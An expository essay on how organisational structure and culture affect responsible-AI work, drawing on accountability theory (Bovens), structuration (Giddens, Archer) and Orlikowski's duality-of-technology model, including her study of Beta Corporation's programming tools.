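# How organisational structure and culture shape the practice of AI ethics

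## AI ethics work and the organisations that do it

AI ethics work is the paid or unpaid work of finding, preventing or taking responsibility for harm from artificial intelligence systems. Companies often call it "responsible AI". The harm might come from a hiring model that ranks women below equally qualified men, or from a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. According to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), most technology companies began to engage actively with the subject in 2018. Public agencies and civil society organisations also do this work.

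Organisations now do a good deal of AI ethics work. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, reports that 11% of businesses had no responsible AI policy in 2025, down from 24%. AI governance jobs grew by 17% over the same year, a figure that IAPP's *A view from DC* traced to a McKinsey survey. IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, also ran its own survey with the firm Credo AI. Its *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) found that 77% of organisations were working on AI governance. That figure is probably too high, because organisations already doing this work are more likely to answer such a survey.

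Organisations have published principles, bought tools and appointed staff, but the effects of these measures are harder to establish. The same measure seems to alter decisions in one place and not in another. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners. In some companies, developers tested their models for unfairness out of habit, especially where the employer helped them learn the tools. In finance, human resources and healthcare, organisations often made fairness testing a formal requirement but assigned nobody with the expertise to do it, so staff improvised. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies give this work a lower priority than other AI development.

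Interviews were the main method in 106 of the reviewed papers, and the interviewees were often the people doing the neglected work, who would be the first to notice the neglect. Only two papers reported controlled experiments, and only nine included participants from Asia. The review is therefore good evidence that the complaint is widespread, but much weaker evidence of how often a given tool changes a given decision.

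Companies put their ethics programmes into practice unevenly before they took up AI ethics. In *Responsible AI Practices* (2025), Ruster cites a 1999 study by Weaver, Treviño and Cochran of ethics programmes in the Fortune 1000, the largest American companies by revenue. Most firms had adopted the low-cost measures, namely codes and policies, but they differed widely in how far they put them into practice.

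### The daily work

Much AI ethics work is testing. In fairness testing, an engineer or data scientist compares a system's outputs across demographic groups and looks for the source of any systematic difference. In red-teaming, testers try to make a system fail, for instance by coaxing a chatbot into giving harmful advice. Other staff work on explainability, showing why a model gave the answer it did. Deng and colleagues found that before 2022 few practitioners knew the open-source toolkits for these tasks, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn. Since 2023, researchers have found many more people using the toolkits and adapting them to their own products.

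Documentation records what a team built and how, including where the training data came from, how the model performed in tests, and what users later reported. A model card is a short, structured description of a model, and a datasheet is the equivalent for a dataset. Studies from 2018 to 2022 often found no such records. More recently, some employers have begun to count good documentation towards employees' performance targets, which gives staff a reason to do this tedious work well.

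In a review, someone examines a system against a policy or standard, before release or at intervals afterwards. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) included four practitioners who worked at or with the same e-commerce platform. One, a senior programme manager, owns the red-teaming protocols, periodically checks whether the company's controls are current, and reports to leadership on red-teaming while her teams test several products in parallel. Another, a risk and compliance lead, evaluates systems against internal policy and grades the severity of reported failures. The group's duties also include safety evaluations before release and tracking findings through the company's governance process. Because these duties are divided, several people may handle a single bad output before anyone decides what to do about it.

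When a reviewer and a product team disagree, the reviewer can escalate the matter to someone with more authority. Data annotators, who label the examples from which a model learns, often have no good channel for escalating concerns. They tend to work for outside vendors, and Deng and colleagues found few ways for them to object to labelling instructions that might encode bias.

Refusal is the last resort, as when an engineer declines to build a feature or a reviewer withholds approval. Ruster draws here on research by Widder and colleagues, who found that software engineers thought they could respond to an ethical concern by proposing a technical fix, making a business case against the harm, or refusing the task openly or covertly. Some also thought of legal action, boycotts and collective bargaining.

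Early studies of AI ethics work mostly found individual advocates who had taken it on themselves. Later studies found dedicated engineers, designers, user researchers, ethics specialists and policy analysts. According to IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report* (2025), companies tend to build these teams in steps, first giving the work to existing staff and later hiring senior managers and executives. Many people therefore do AI ethics work on top of another job, and their managers judge them mainly on that other job.

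### Structure and culture

Organisational structure is the formal arrangement of tasks, authority, resources, reporting lines and measures of success. Organisational culture consists of shared assumptions and norms about what matters, what is normal and what people may say.

Suppose a company's written policy gives a safety reviewer the power to stop a release. That rule is part of the company's structure, and an executive could repeal it immediately. Now suppose that everyone in the company, including the reviewer, believes nobody should ever use the power, because a launch date is a promise and people who break promises don't get promoted. That belief is part of the company's culture. It isn't written down, so an executive can't repeal it. New staff learn it from what happened to the last person who objected, or from noticing that nobody has ever objected.

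In this company, the veto has no effect. A smaller firm without such a rule might still hold back a product because colleagues treat a serious objection as a reason to wait.

An outsider can't tell from a year without vetoes alone whether a company's ethics reviewer is afraid to object or whether teams fix problems early because they expect the reviewer to stop them otherwise. To tell which is true, a researcher has to find out what teams changed before the review and what people think would happen if the reviewer said no.

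*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), a study from inside one technology organisation, shows how easily structure and culture get mixed up. The organisation wanted all its staff to adopt responsible AI (RAI) processes, and the researchers planned to help by strengthening its templates, checklists and audits. They came to think that the forms were a lesser problem than practitioners' sense of disconnection from them and resistance to using them. The researchers observed only meetings and working sessions, and acknowledged that people may have discussed the subject differently elsewhere. Resistance is also not always cultural. A developer may skip a checklist because she and her colleagues think it has nothing to do with their model, or because her manager allots no hours to it. A new template would solve neither problem, but the lack of hours is a structural problem that a manager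 could fix.

### What accountability consists of

People often call an organisation accountable just to praise it. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguished this sense of accountability, as a virtue, from a narrower one, as a mechanism through which one party can hold another to account. The narrower sense is more useful for studying AI ethics work because an observer can check whether the mechanism exists.

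The usual definition of accountability as a mechanism comes from an earlier article by Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist, and the consequences include fines, dismissal, bad publicity and vetoes. In the example of the stopped release, the product team is the actor, its preparation of the launch is the conduct, the reviewer is the forum, and the blocked launch is the consequence.

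Neither transparency nor giving orders meets this test, though people commonly call both accountability. Publishing information does not oblige any particular forum to scrutinise it, so a model card on a public website creates no accountability until someone can question the team about its contents. A manager who sets a budget or issues a directive controls her staff, but she holds them to account only when they have to explain themselves to her.

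Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include sanctions. Some think reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sided with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, since otherwise the actor is only supplying information, without any commitment. He added that the forum need not impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman or audit office usually cannot enforce its recommendations, but parliament can press the minister, who can press the agency. By the same logic, an ethics adviser with no formal power can be part of a working accountability relation if the chief executive reliably acts on her reports.

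Bovens's definition of accountability fits AI ethics work imperfectly in one respect. He had the institutions of the European Union in mind and treated accountability as something that happens after the fact, whereas much AI ethics work happens before release. A pre-release review still counts as accountability when the team has to justify choices it has already made about data and testing, but a brainstorming session about possible harms does not, even if it is useful.

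### Four accountability gaps

An accountability gap exists where harm or neglect occurs and no one with the power to prevent it has to answer for it. There are four kinds, depending on which part of the accountability relationship is missing.

In the simplest case, nobody is assigned AI ethics work. A practitioner interviewed for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) described running into the question "Whose job is this?" Large organisations are prone to this because many people contribute a little to each outcome, so no one person made the decision and an outsider cannot work out whom to ask. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Supply chains add to the difficulty because, as Stanford HAI notes, it is unclear whether the company that develops an AI system or the customer that buys it should answer for it. There is some sign of the same confusion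 inside organisations. In a survey by ISACA, an association of IT audit and governance professionals, 20% of respondents did not know how humans oversee AI decisions where they work, though some of them may have been unaware of an arrangement that exists (*AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape*).

In other organisations, somebody has the task but lacks the authority to carry it out. The software engineers studied by Widder and colleagues could identify a wide range of ethical concerns without a checklist but, in Ruster's summary, lacked the power to resolve them. Some kept quiet because they could not afford to lose the income, feared being blacklisted, or needed the job for a visa. A head of responsible AI with no say over launch dates is in a similar position. If a release causes harm, she will have to explain it even though she could not have stopped it, and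 the executive who could have stopped it will not have to.

A capable person may also have both the task and the authority to do it, but not have to answer to any forum. For example, a product chief may ship a system when no board, regulator, court or affected person has a right to an explanation. Public reports and stakeholder panels may not solve this problem. Bovens doubted that they were a form of accountability for public agencies, partly because they do not always involve a clearly defined forum with the standing to debate the account.

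Finally, a forum may be able to ask questions but not impose sanctions. In September 2026 six AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with the White House that provides for internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but the government announced no means of enforcing them (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, 2026). In December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, but the pledges remained voluntary and set no deadline for completing the audits (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). It is debatable whether sanctions are entirely absent. Each company also aims to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by 31 January 2027, and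 a board can discipline executives. A damning audit, if published, would also do some damage to a company's reputation, which Bovens would count as a consequence. But the accord itself sets no penalty for a company that an auditor finds has broken its promises.

These gaps need different fixes. Hiring someone solves the problem of an unassigned task, but it doesn't help a reviewer whom product managers can ignore. Growth in governance jobs is therefore weak evidence that accountability has grown.

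### The thesis

Organisation theorists argue that a technology does not change practice by itself, which would explain why the same measure works in one place and fails in another. The people who build and use a technology work within an organisation that rewards some actions and discourages others, and its makers build some of their own organisation's priorities into it. Applied to AI ethics, this means that a fairness toolkit, a review board or a set of principles changes decisions only as far as people can act on it within the organisation's structure and culture. This thesis may be wrong, or only partly right. If one tool produced much the same changes in companies with very different structures and cultures, the organisation would matter less than the theorists suppose. In their 2021 interview study, Rakova and colleagues applied the argument to AI ethics work, drawing on the organisation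 theorist Wanda Orlikowski. Other researchers had already described organisational obstacles to such work.

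## Structuration: how action and social structure produce each other

An organisation's structure and culture may limit what people can do with an ethics tool, but people made both and could presumably have made them differently. Even so, a company can replace most of a product team and keep making the same decisions. Sociologists have long disagreed about whether social structure explains what people do or people's choices explain the structure.

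Functionalists and structuralists started with structure. Functionalists explained a practice by what it contributed to society as a whole, while structuralists looked for hidden codes beneath what people say and do. Neither paid much attention to people's own reasons. Interpretive sociologists started with those reasons but said little about social constraint. In *The Constitution of Society*, the British sociologist Anthony Giddens (1984) accused functionalists and structuralists of an "imperialism of the social object" and interpretive sociologists of an "imperialism of the subject", and set out to end both.

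Giddens wanted social scientists to study practices, which are things people do repeatedly in recognisably similar ways. Holding a weekly meeting is a practice, and so is filling in a model card. His theory, which he called structuration, explains how people keep practices going or change them.

### Rules and resources

Giddens defined structure as the rules and resources that people draw on when they act. He thought most social scientists pictured it as something like the girders of a building, standing outside people and holding them in place. His definition is much broader than an organisation's formal structure, and it also includes most of the organisation's culture.

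For Giddens, knowing a rule mainly means knowing how to carry on an activity, whether or not the rule is written down. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Wittgenstein, in which one person writes down a series of numbers and another works out how to continue it. If the series is 1, 5, 11, 19, the formula is n² + n − 1. The second person may continue the series correctly without being able to state the formula, and someone else may recite the formula without being able to use it. A written law or policy is only somebody's interpretation of a rule, and writing it down may change how people apply it. For example, a company's release policy might allow anyone to object in a meeting, while in practice people object privately the day before or not at all.

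Resources come in two kinds. Authoritative resources give someone command over other people, as a manager has over her team. Allocative resources give control over material things, such as money and computers.

Giddens's central claim, the duality of structure, is that structure is both the medium and the outcome of practice. A person who speaks English uses its grammar to form a sentence, and by speaking correctly she unintentionally helps keep that grammar in use. The grammar constrains what she can say but also enables her to say it. On this view, structure exists only in what people do and in their memory of how to do it.

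Giddens warned that the comparison with language is limited. Speakers of English share roughly the same grammar, but people hold very different positions in a social system, and their habits affect it to very different degrees. A chief executive who skips safety briefings does more to make them optional than an intern who does the same.

### The release meeting

According to Giddens, people create and recreate meaning, power and norms whenever they interact. *The Duality of Technology* (Orlikowski, 1991), which extends his theory to technology, describes how each of these works inside an organisation. They can be separated only for analysis, since any real interaction involves all three at once.

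At a hypothetical company, managers meet every Thursday to approve releases of AI systems. A product team presents its test results, the head of product asks whether anyone has questions, and the group approves the release. A responsible AI reviewer attends. She and several others asked questions in January, but by June nobody did.

People understand one another through interpretive schemes, their shared knowledge of what words and gestures mean. Giddens called the corresponding structure signification. In January, "ready" might have meant that the team had looked hard for ways the system could hurt someone. After twenty approvals based on a slide of passed tests, it means that the slide is complete. Asking a question, which used to show interest, now suggests that the questioner hasn't read the slides or doesn't trust the team.

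Giddens defined power as the capacity to get things done, which people exercise through resources. Because every social system distributes resources unequally, he called this structure domination. The head of product has authoritative resources, since she sets the agenda and gives each team ten minutes. The product teams have allocative resources, namely computers and the money to run tests. The reviewer has neither, so she can't run her own tests and has to rely on the teams' figures. Every approval based on those figures confirms that they are good enough, which weakens her case for a budget.

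Norms are conventions about proper conduct, and people enforce them with sanctions. Giddens called this structure legitimation. The company has no rule against questions, but when the reviewer asked one in March, the chair glanced at the clock and suggested discussing it "offline", and a colleague later told her that she had embarrassed the team. Giddens thought it was a serious mistake to underestimate such informal sanctions. He cited experiments in which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel had people break small conventions of everyday conversation, and the others became surprisingly upset.

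Suppose the reviewer has doubts about the twenty-first system. In January she could have raised them as part of her job, but in June she also has to explain why this system deserves a question when the last twenty didn't. She has to explain this in front of a sales manager who has already promised customers a date because approval always comes. If she keeps quiet, the next person with a doubt will have twenty-one precedents to argue against.

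Silence is not always a bad sign. If the first twenty systems were simple and worked well, the group has some reason to ask fewer questions. The danger is that the group will, out of habit, handle the twenty-first the same way when it is a model for screening job applicants.

### What people know and what they intend

Giddens insisted that people know a great deal about what they are doing. He distinguished discursive knowledge, which they can state, from practical knowledge, which they use without being able to put it into words. Much of what they know is practical. Everyone at the release meeting can state the approval policy. They also know how long a pause after "any questions?" is normal and which tone makes a question sound like an attack, but few could explain either.

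Giddens argued that researchers miss much of what people know about their own actions if they count only what people can put into words. In interviews about AI ethics work, for example, staff who would never raise a concern may still honestly say that they are free to. Most of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed relied on interviews, so that literature probably captures complaints better than habits. Sitting in on meetings would help, although people may behave differently in front of an observer.

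People also bring about things they neither intend nor notice. Giddens illustrated this with a model of ethnic segregation. Someone scatters two kinds of coin at random over a chessboard, then moves each coin until at least half its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up sharply divided, even though no coin needs a large majority of its own kind around it. If residents chose homes in this way, the segregation would be "everyone's doing and no one's". The silence at the release meeting arises in a similar way. Each member wants only to get through the agenda, and together they produce a forum that no longer questions anyone. This resembles the problem of many hands, except that here the members' combined actions have disabled the forum itself.

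In Giddens's theory, such consequences can become conditions of later action. He distinguished this from functionalism. For Giddens, a need doesn't explain how anything comes to exist or continue, so the company's need to look responsible would not explain why it keeps its empty meeting. A researcher still has to show who calls the meeting each week, why they do it, and what follows.

The members are still agents in Giddens's sense, because they could act otherwise, whatever they intend. Even someone who "has no choice" is acting, unlike someone who blinks at a sudden movement. And because superiors depend on subordinates to get things done, subordinates always have some means of influencing them, which Giddens called the dialectic of control. The head of product needs the reviewer's name in the minutes, so the reviewer could withhold it, or ask that the minutes record her question and the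 lack of an answer. But Giddens added that people's ability to use such means varies greatly. A reviewer whose visa depends on her job is much less free to use them than a colleague who has the same options but also has savings and a job offer.

The theory is less specific about why people change a practice after reproducing it for months. Sewell suggested in *A Theory of Structure* that people belong to several structures at once and can apply what they learned in one to another. For example, an engineer who used to work in aviation may see raising a challenge before launch as routine, and her example may make it routine for others.

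### Archer's objection

The sociologist Margaret Archer has criticised this account since 1982. She calls it "central conflation" because Giddens merges structure with agency (people's capacity to act) instead of reducing one to the other. In the interview *Contributions to realist social theory* (Archer and Morgan, 2020), she argued that anyone who merges the two can no longer examine how they affect each other. Scambler agrees in *Sketches From a Sociologist's Career* that merging them rules out studying their relative influence.

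This is a serious problem because a researcher can show that one thing causes another only by identifying them separately. If the culture of silence in the release meeting exists only in people's not asking questions and in their memory of not asking, then saying that the culture stops them from asking comes close to saying that they don't ask because they don't ask.

Archer separates structure from agency partly by their different properties, such as the centralisation of an education system and a person's ability to reflect on her situation. She also separates them in time, because a structure exists before the actions that change it and the changed structure comes after them. Her method follows a cycle from T1 to T4. At T1 people are in a structure inherited from earlier people. Between T2 and T3 they act within it, often in conflict with one another. At T4 they have either changed the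 structure (morphogenesis) or left it much as it was (morphostasis), and the next cycle starts from the result.

She developed the method by comparing schooling in England and France. In the 1960s both countries had schools, universities, teachers and textbooks, but England organised them locally and France centrally. English teachers and outside groups could start changes themselves, and change came gradually. In France most changes had to go through national politics, so they came in bursts of legislation, interrupted by protest. England and France also differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't prove that centralisation caused these different patterns of change. But it does let a researcher describe the structure without first describing how today's teachers behave.

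At the invented company, T1 is January. The charter already makes the head of product the chair, and bonuses depend on launch dates. Perhaps none of the current members made either decision. From January to June the members ask questions, get put off and learn to stop asking. At T4 the chair cuts each team's time from ten minutes to five because nobody uses the rest, and the next reviewer starts with the five-minute limit. Robert Archer (1999), who made a similar case in the sociology of education, objected that structuration theory makes structure seem open to change at any moment. In this example, a new reviewer can ask a question at her first meeting, but she can't abolish the launch bonus.

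### The replies

Giddens's own book contains part of the answer. He wrote that structural properties can stretch far beyond any individual's control, and his feedback loops take time, since what people do one week affects what they can do later. He also let researchers study the two sides separately, either by taking the rules and resources as given and setting people's skills aside, or by studying people's conduct and setting the institutions aside. He objected only to mistaking this convenient method for a fact about the world.

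Piiroinen (2014), in *For "Central Conflation"*, accepts Archer's label and defends the position because he holds that individuals and society depend on each other and do not form separate levels of reality. A worry about treating structures as if they were people underlies this view. The philosopher Rom Harré held that only people can make or change social reality. *Social Causation* replies that people can't cause anything social without structures either, and that accepting this doesn't require merging the two as Giddens did.

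Others have looked for common ground. Rob Stones, who revised Giddens's theory, separates the external conditions a person faces, what she knows of them, what she does, and what results, a sequence close to Archer's cycle. *Can Structuration and Morphogenesis Be Compatible?* (2024), a chapter in a book that answers Archer's critics, discusses his proposal and finds that the core concepts of the two theories don't prevent combining them. *Morphogenesis in Complex Adaptive Sociocultural Systems* (2026) is more critical of Archer. It accepts, as Giddens occasionally did, that separating structures from actors is sometimes useful for analysis, but rejects her stronger claim that they are substantially distinct. It prefers the earlier theory of Walter Buckley, from whom she took the idea of morphogenesis.

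Archer's insistence on establishing when things happened is the part of her view that helps explain an organisation, and it is compatible with Giddens's method. A researcher who followed Giddens would sit in on the release meeting, learn what its members take for granted, and show how they maintain the silence each week. That would explain why the silence lasts, but it wouldn't show whether the bonus scheme contributed to it. For that, the researcher would need to know whether questions became rarer after the company introduced the bonuses, and whether they stayed common at a similar company without bonuses.

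Giddens's theory can't replace such comparisons, because it fits every outcome. If the members stay silent, they reproduce the structure, and if they speak up, they change it. Giddens didn't intend the theory to predict which they would do. He denied that the social sciences could have universal laws, since people learn about the conditions they act in and may then act differently. For example, the head of product might read about meetings like hers and appoint someone each week to argue against the release.

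## The duality of technology: Orlikowski's model

Jones and Karsten (2003), in *Structuration Theory and Information Systems Research*, found very few direct remarks about technology in Giddens's work. In one, he said in effect that technology does nothing except through what people do with it. Yet people in organisations do much of their work through software. At the release meeting, for instance, the test results on the slides come from a program that somebody wrote and somebody else chose to buy.

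Wanda Orlikowski, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, extended Giddens's theory to technology. She had started as a programmer. In *An Interview with Wanda Orlikowski* (Shove, Baeriswyl and Orlikowski, 2025), she recalled studying computer systems in South Africa, designing databases, and moving to New York for a technical doctorate. Her department required one outside course, and she took sociology. Giddens appealed to her partly because she had grown up under apartheid, a structure that in her view existed only because everybody enacted it every day. When she began to study technology at work, she was surprised that so many researchers treated it as a force with fixed effects, because she had built systems and knew how many choices went into them. She responded with *The Duality of Technology*, a working paper that *Organization Science* published in 1992.

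### Two incomplete views

Many earlier researchers had assumed what Orlikowski called a technological imperative. They measured an organisation's technology and looked for its effect on things like centralisation or workers' job satisfaction. Some allowed the effect to vary with circumstances, but they still treated technology as the cause. Such a researcher would expect a fairness toolkit to reduce discrimination by a roughly predictable amount wherever a company installed it. Orlikowski objected that this approach left out the people who develop, adapt and change technology.

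Other researchers saw technology as the product of choice and interpretation. Shoshana Zuboff, for example, argued that managers could have information technology designed either to control and deskill workers or to give them more skill and responsibility. Orlikowski thought this argument relied too much on good intentions. Workplace politics, competition and unforeseen consequences can make a well-designed system fail, as happened in several of Zuboff's own cases. Sociologists who studied how groups come to agree on what a technology means tended to neglect its physical side. Marxist writers explained well how managers use technology to serve their own interests, but portrayed the workers who operated it as nearly powerless.

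Orlikowski thought both camps were partly right and disagreed because they studied technology in different places and at different times. Often one company designs a technology and another uses it. Researchers who visit the designers see people arguing over what to build, while those who visit the customer see a finished object that nobody there remembers choosing.

Orlikowski narrowed the word "technology" to material artefacts, meaning hardware and software. Some theorists had broadened it to include tasks, techniques and knowledge, so that schools and service firms would have technologies too. She objected that this made it impossible to ask how people interact with the artefacts. On her 1992 definition, a fairness toolkit is a technology, but a set of AI principles or a review board is not.

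### Three components and four influences

The model has three components. Human agents are the people who design a technology, use it or make decisions about it. Technology is the artefact they use in their work. Institutional properties are the features of an organisation and its surroundings that influence what people do. Inside the organisation, they include its strategy, culture, division of labour, control mechanisms and standard procedures. Outside it, they include regulation, competition, professional norms and the state of the economy. Institutional properties therefore cover both organisational structure and culture.

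Four influences connect these components. Suppose that the company with the Thursday release meeting buys a fairness toolkit from a vendor.

In Orlikowski's model, people make a technology both when they design it and when they use it. The vendor's engineers decided which groups the toolkit compares and how large a gap between them counts as a failure. Users maintain the toolkit, adjust it and give it a meaning, and it has no effect unless someone runs it.

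Technology mediates what people do, both enabling and constraining them. The toolkit lets a data scientist compare twenty groups in a minute, but she probably won't examine a group that is missing from its menu. Orlikowski insisted that technology conditions people's actions but cannot determine them, because someone has to use it and could use it differently.

Institutional properties affect how people design and use technology. If the data scientist's manager allows her one afternoon for testing, she will probably leave the vendor's settings unchanged. Institutions influence designers too. Orlikowski cited a comparison of numerically controlled machine tools, which follow programmed instructions, in the United States and Norway. The two countries had different funding, labour relations and cultural traditions, and they produced very different machines.

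Finally, the use of technology reinforces or transforms institutional properties. Orlikowski thought it usually reinforces them, mostly without users noticing. Each time the members of the release meeting accept a pass from the toolkit without discussion, they reinforce the idea that "fair" means "passed the test". If the data scientist instead uses the toolkit to get a release delayed, other teams may start to expect questions about fairness, and the company's norms begin to change.

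The "duality of technology" is the combination of the first two influences: people make technology, and it then shapes what people do. The second half is easier to see because users eventually forget that people made the technology. Forgetting this is useful up to a point, because people can make a call without rethinking the telephone each time, but it can also be dangerous. Orlikowski took an example from the sociologist Brian Wynne, who studied a water tunnel in northern England. In the 1970s its designers expected industry and housing in Lancashire to grow, so they assumed that the pumps would run continually at full capacity. The region's economy declined instead, and the operators left the system idle for weeks at a time. A large void formed in the tunnel, and eventually methane exploded there and killed people. The operators didn't know that safe operation depended on a forecast of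 economic growth, and the designers who could have told them had left long before.

An AI system can carry an outdated assumption in the same way. If developers tested a hiring model on applicants for office jobs, a company that later uses it for warehouse jobs may not know that the test results no longer apply. A model card could record how the model was tested, but this helps only if someone at the company reads it.

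### Design mode, use mode and interpretive flexibility

In the model, people interact with technology in two modes. In design mode, they build into it knowledge of the work, resources for doing it and norms about how to do it properly. These match Giddens's three dimensions of structure. In use mode, they give the technology a shared meaning and draw on what the designers built in. Orlikowski separated the modes only for analysis. For example, a worker who changes a program's settings halfway through a task is designing and using it almost at once.

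How far users can shape a technology varies. Orlikowski borrowed the term interpretive flexibility from the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker for the degree to which users help constitute a technology. They do so physically when they alter the artefact and socially when they change its meaning or purpose. For example, a team could change a toolkit physically by rewriting its code. It could also leave the code alone and change the toolkit socially, by running it at the start of a project to find problems instead of at the end to get approval.

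Interpretive flexibility is a property of the relationship between people and a technology, so the same program can be flexible for one group and rigid for another. It depends on the artefact, the users' experience and motivation, and their circumstances, such as who assigns tasks and who controls the money. Orlikowski expected it to be low where designers and users are far apart and higher where users help with development and trials. She also expected it to decrease over time as people settle into habits.

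Even technologies that seem rigid leave users some room to decide how to use them. In a factory that Orlikowski cited, engineers had trouble integrating a new grinding machine, so they set up a temporary manual procedure. The procedure was inefficient, but the operators came to rely on it and stopped the engineers from removing it once the machine was working fully. By then it had become the normal way to run the machine, although nobody had designed the machine to work that way.

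### The Beta study

Orlikowski illustrated the model with a study of Beta Corporation, a software consultancy. In 1987 Beta employed over 13,000 consultants in about 200 offices across more than 50 countries and earned $600 million in fees. Most of its staff were functional consultants, who built custom software for clients. About 3% were technical consultants, who supported them and did research and development.

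Orlikowski spent eight months at Beta and at the offices of its clients. She chose five projects, four large and one small, to see the firm's programming tools in every major phase of the work, from analysing a client's requirements to testing the finished system. She spent about four weeks on each, watching teams work, and tried the tools herself. She also conducted 120 formal interviews, lasting an hour and a half on average.

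The tools came out of a management strategy. About a decade earlier, Beta's senior managers had decided that projects should take less time and fewer people. They also wanted each senior manager to supervise more consultants, and they wanted to depend less on specialist knowledge of clients' many computer systems, which was hard to acquire and soon out of date. So they gave the technical consultants the money, time and authority to automate part of the work.

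To automate the work, the technical consultants first had to describe it, so they turned to Beta's official methodology. It had grown out of informal checklists and prescribed the stages of a project, the tasks in each stage, the skills required and the quality checks. Consultants had treated it as a rough guide and often ignored it, but once the technical consultants had turned it into software, managers could enforce it. Beta had already standardised the work on paper, and the tools extended that standardisation to what people did each day. The technical consultants and management both assumed that software development is an orderly sequence of steps, and that the people using the tools would know little about computers and should follow the prompts. The technical consultants built these assumptions into the tools.

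Screen design shows how this worked. Consultants used to position every data field by hand, on paper or on a display, which was slow and tedious. With the tools, they typed in a list of fields and the program arranged them. If they had forgotten a field, they could add it and generate a new screen. But the tools offered only certain formats, and a screen that didn't fit them had to be made by hand. A senior manager told Orlikowski that some consultants, left to themselves, might turn out to be Michelangelos but others might be Jackson Pollocks, and that the limited formats were meant to keep screens consistent.

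Consultants could still make a screen by hand, but it took longer, and Beta's schedules were very tight. Those who worked outside the tools could also expect a reprimand. So when clients wanted a different layout, consultants told them that the tools would work only one way. They did not mention the manual alternative, and clients who knew little about computers believed them. Orlikowski concluded that people can construct a "technological imperative" themselves. The constraint came from project managers' pressure on consultants, who presented it to clients as a limit of the software.

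The excuse also weakens accountability, a consequence Orlikowski did not pursue. A client who believes that the software dictates the layout has no reason to ask who chose the formats or set the schedule. Similarly, when an official tells a rejected applicant that "the system" made the decision, the applicant doesn't know to question the people who chose the system, set its threshold and decided whether staff could overrule it.

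Using the tools also changed Beta. Consultants began to see clients' problems in terms of what the tools could produce. "We all think screens and reports," a senior consultant said. Another consultant compared the work to picking from a pack of cards, where nobody can pick the 53rd. Managers gained power because they could control how consultants worked on distant projects and more easily replace one with another. A senior manager told Orlikowski, "We are no longer dependent on the knowledge in people's heads." Because Beta made the tools compulsory on all large projects, using them became part of being professional.

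Some consultants resisted the tools, which wouldn't let them start certain tasks until they had completed others to a specified level. Many consultants thought this wasted time. On one project, consultants secretly manipulated their access to the underlying computer system to bypass the tools, and did so for about a month before they were found out. "We were told we weren't team players," a senior consultant recalled. But they also persuaded their project managers that the tools were too restrictive, and Beta assigned a few technical consultants to modify them. The consultants who had resisted gained slightly more say over how and when they used the tools, which Orlikowski called a partial victory.

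Orlikowski expected such resistance to become rarer. The consultants who questioned the tools either had computer science degrees or had built software without the tools. New recruits learned only the tools, so they were less likely to realise that anyone could work differently. Managers had introduced the tools to make consultants more productive, but the new consultants depended on them to be productive at all. Similarly, a data scientist who has only tested for fairness with one toolkit may assume that its list of measures covers the whole subject.

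Beta illustrates the model more than it tests it, since Orlikowski did the fieldwork first and then interpreted it with the model. She had no comparable firm without such tools, so she couldn't tell how much of the narrowing in consultants' thinking came from the tools and how much from the older methodology or the tight schedules. The evidence about the screens is stronger. Consultants could have designed them by hand, so it was clearly Beta's norms and deadlines, not the software, that ruled out most of the alternatives. The month of secret bypassing also shows that the tools did constrain people, who wouldn't have needed to bypass them if the tools had been open to any interpretation.

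### Why Orlikowski revised the model

In the 1992 account, designers put rules, resources and norms into a technology, and users later draw on them. Orlikowski (2000) rejected this view in *Using Technology and Constituting Structures*, quoting her own earlier sentence about what people build into technology as an example of it.

One reason was that people keep changing technologies long after the designers finish. The World Wide Web began in 1989 as a way for physicists to share research, and nobody, including its inventor, foresaw what others would do with it. By 2000 many organisations were buying software that users could reconfigure for themselves. A theory in which a finished product contains a fixed set of structures suited such software poorly.

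Another reason was theoretical. Giddens located structure in practice, so by his definition a voting procedure in meeting software is neither a rule nor a resource until people regularly vote with it. Orlikowski gave the example of programs that sit unopened on office computers, which might one day help to structure somebody's work but do not yet do so.

In the interview with Shove and colleagues, Orlikowski also described the research and reading that had led her to this view. She had compared two organisations that introduced the same program, Lotus Notes, with very different results. She had also read *Cognition in Practice*, the anthropologist Jean Lave's study of how people do arithmetic while shopping. Lave distinguished the supermarket as a building, which is the same for everyone, from the supermarket as each shopper experiences it. A shopper may know some aisles in detail, while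 others hardly exist for her because she never goes down them. Orlikowski applied the same distinction to software.

Jones and Karsten detailed the charge that Orlikowski misread Giddens in the 1992 model. They reviewed 225 articles on information systems that drew on Giddens's ideas, directly or through others, and thought that many later researchers had picked up the misreading from Orlikowski's article. Their main objection was that the model separates structure from the people who act by fixing it in a machine, whereas Giddens had tried to show that structure and action are inseparable. They also objected that the model makes technology too prominent by involving it in three of the four influences. Giddens treated technology as a minor part of social life, if he considered it at all.

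Jones and Karsten argued that if the tools contained Beta's structures, another firm that installed them would reproduce Beta's way of working, whatever its own staff did. Orlikowski had suggested something similar. Beta sold its tools to clients, and she thought that the institutional properties embedded in them would shape how the clients' staff thought and acted. Jones and Karsten replied that if two firms use the same tools in similar ways, it is because their staff draw on the same wider structures, such as the market economy and the way software firms employ people.

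They acknowledged that the 2000 article, published three years before their review, appeared to accept many of these criticisms and avoided treating technology as a container of structures. But they thought nobody had yet used Giddens's theory to give a wholly convincing account of what an information technology is.

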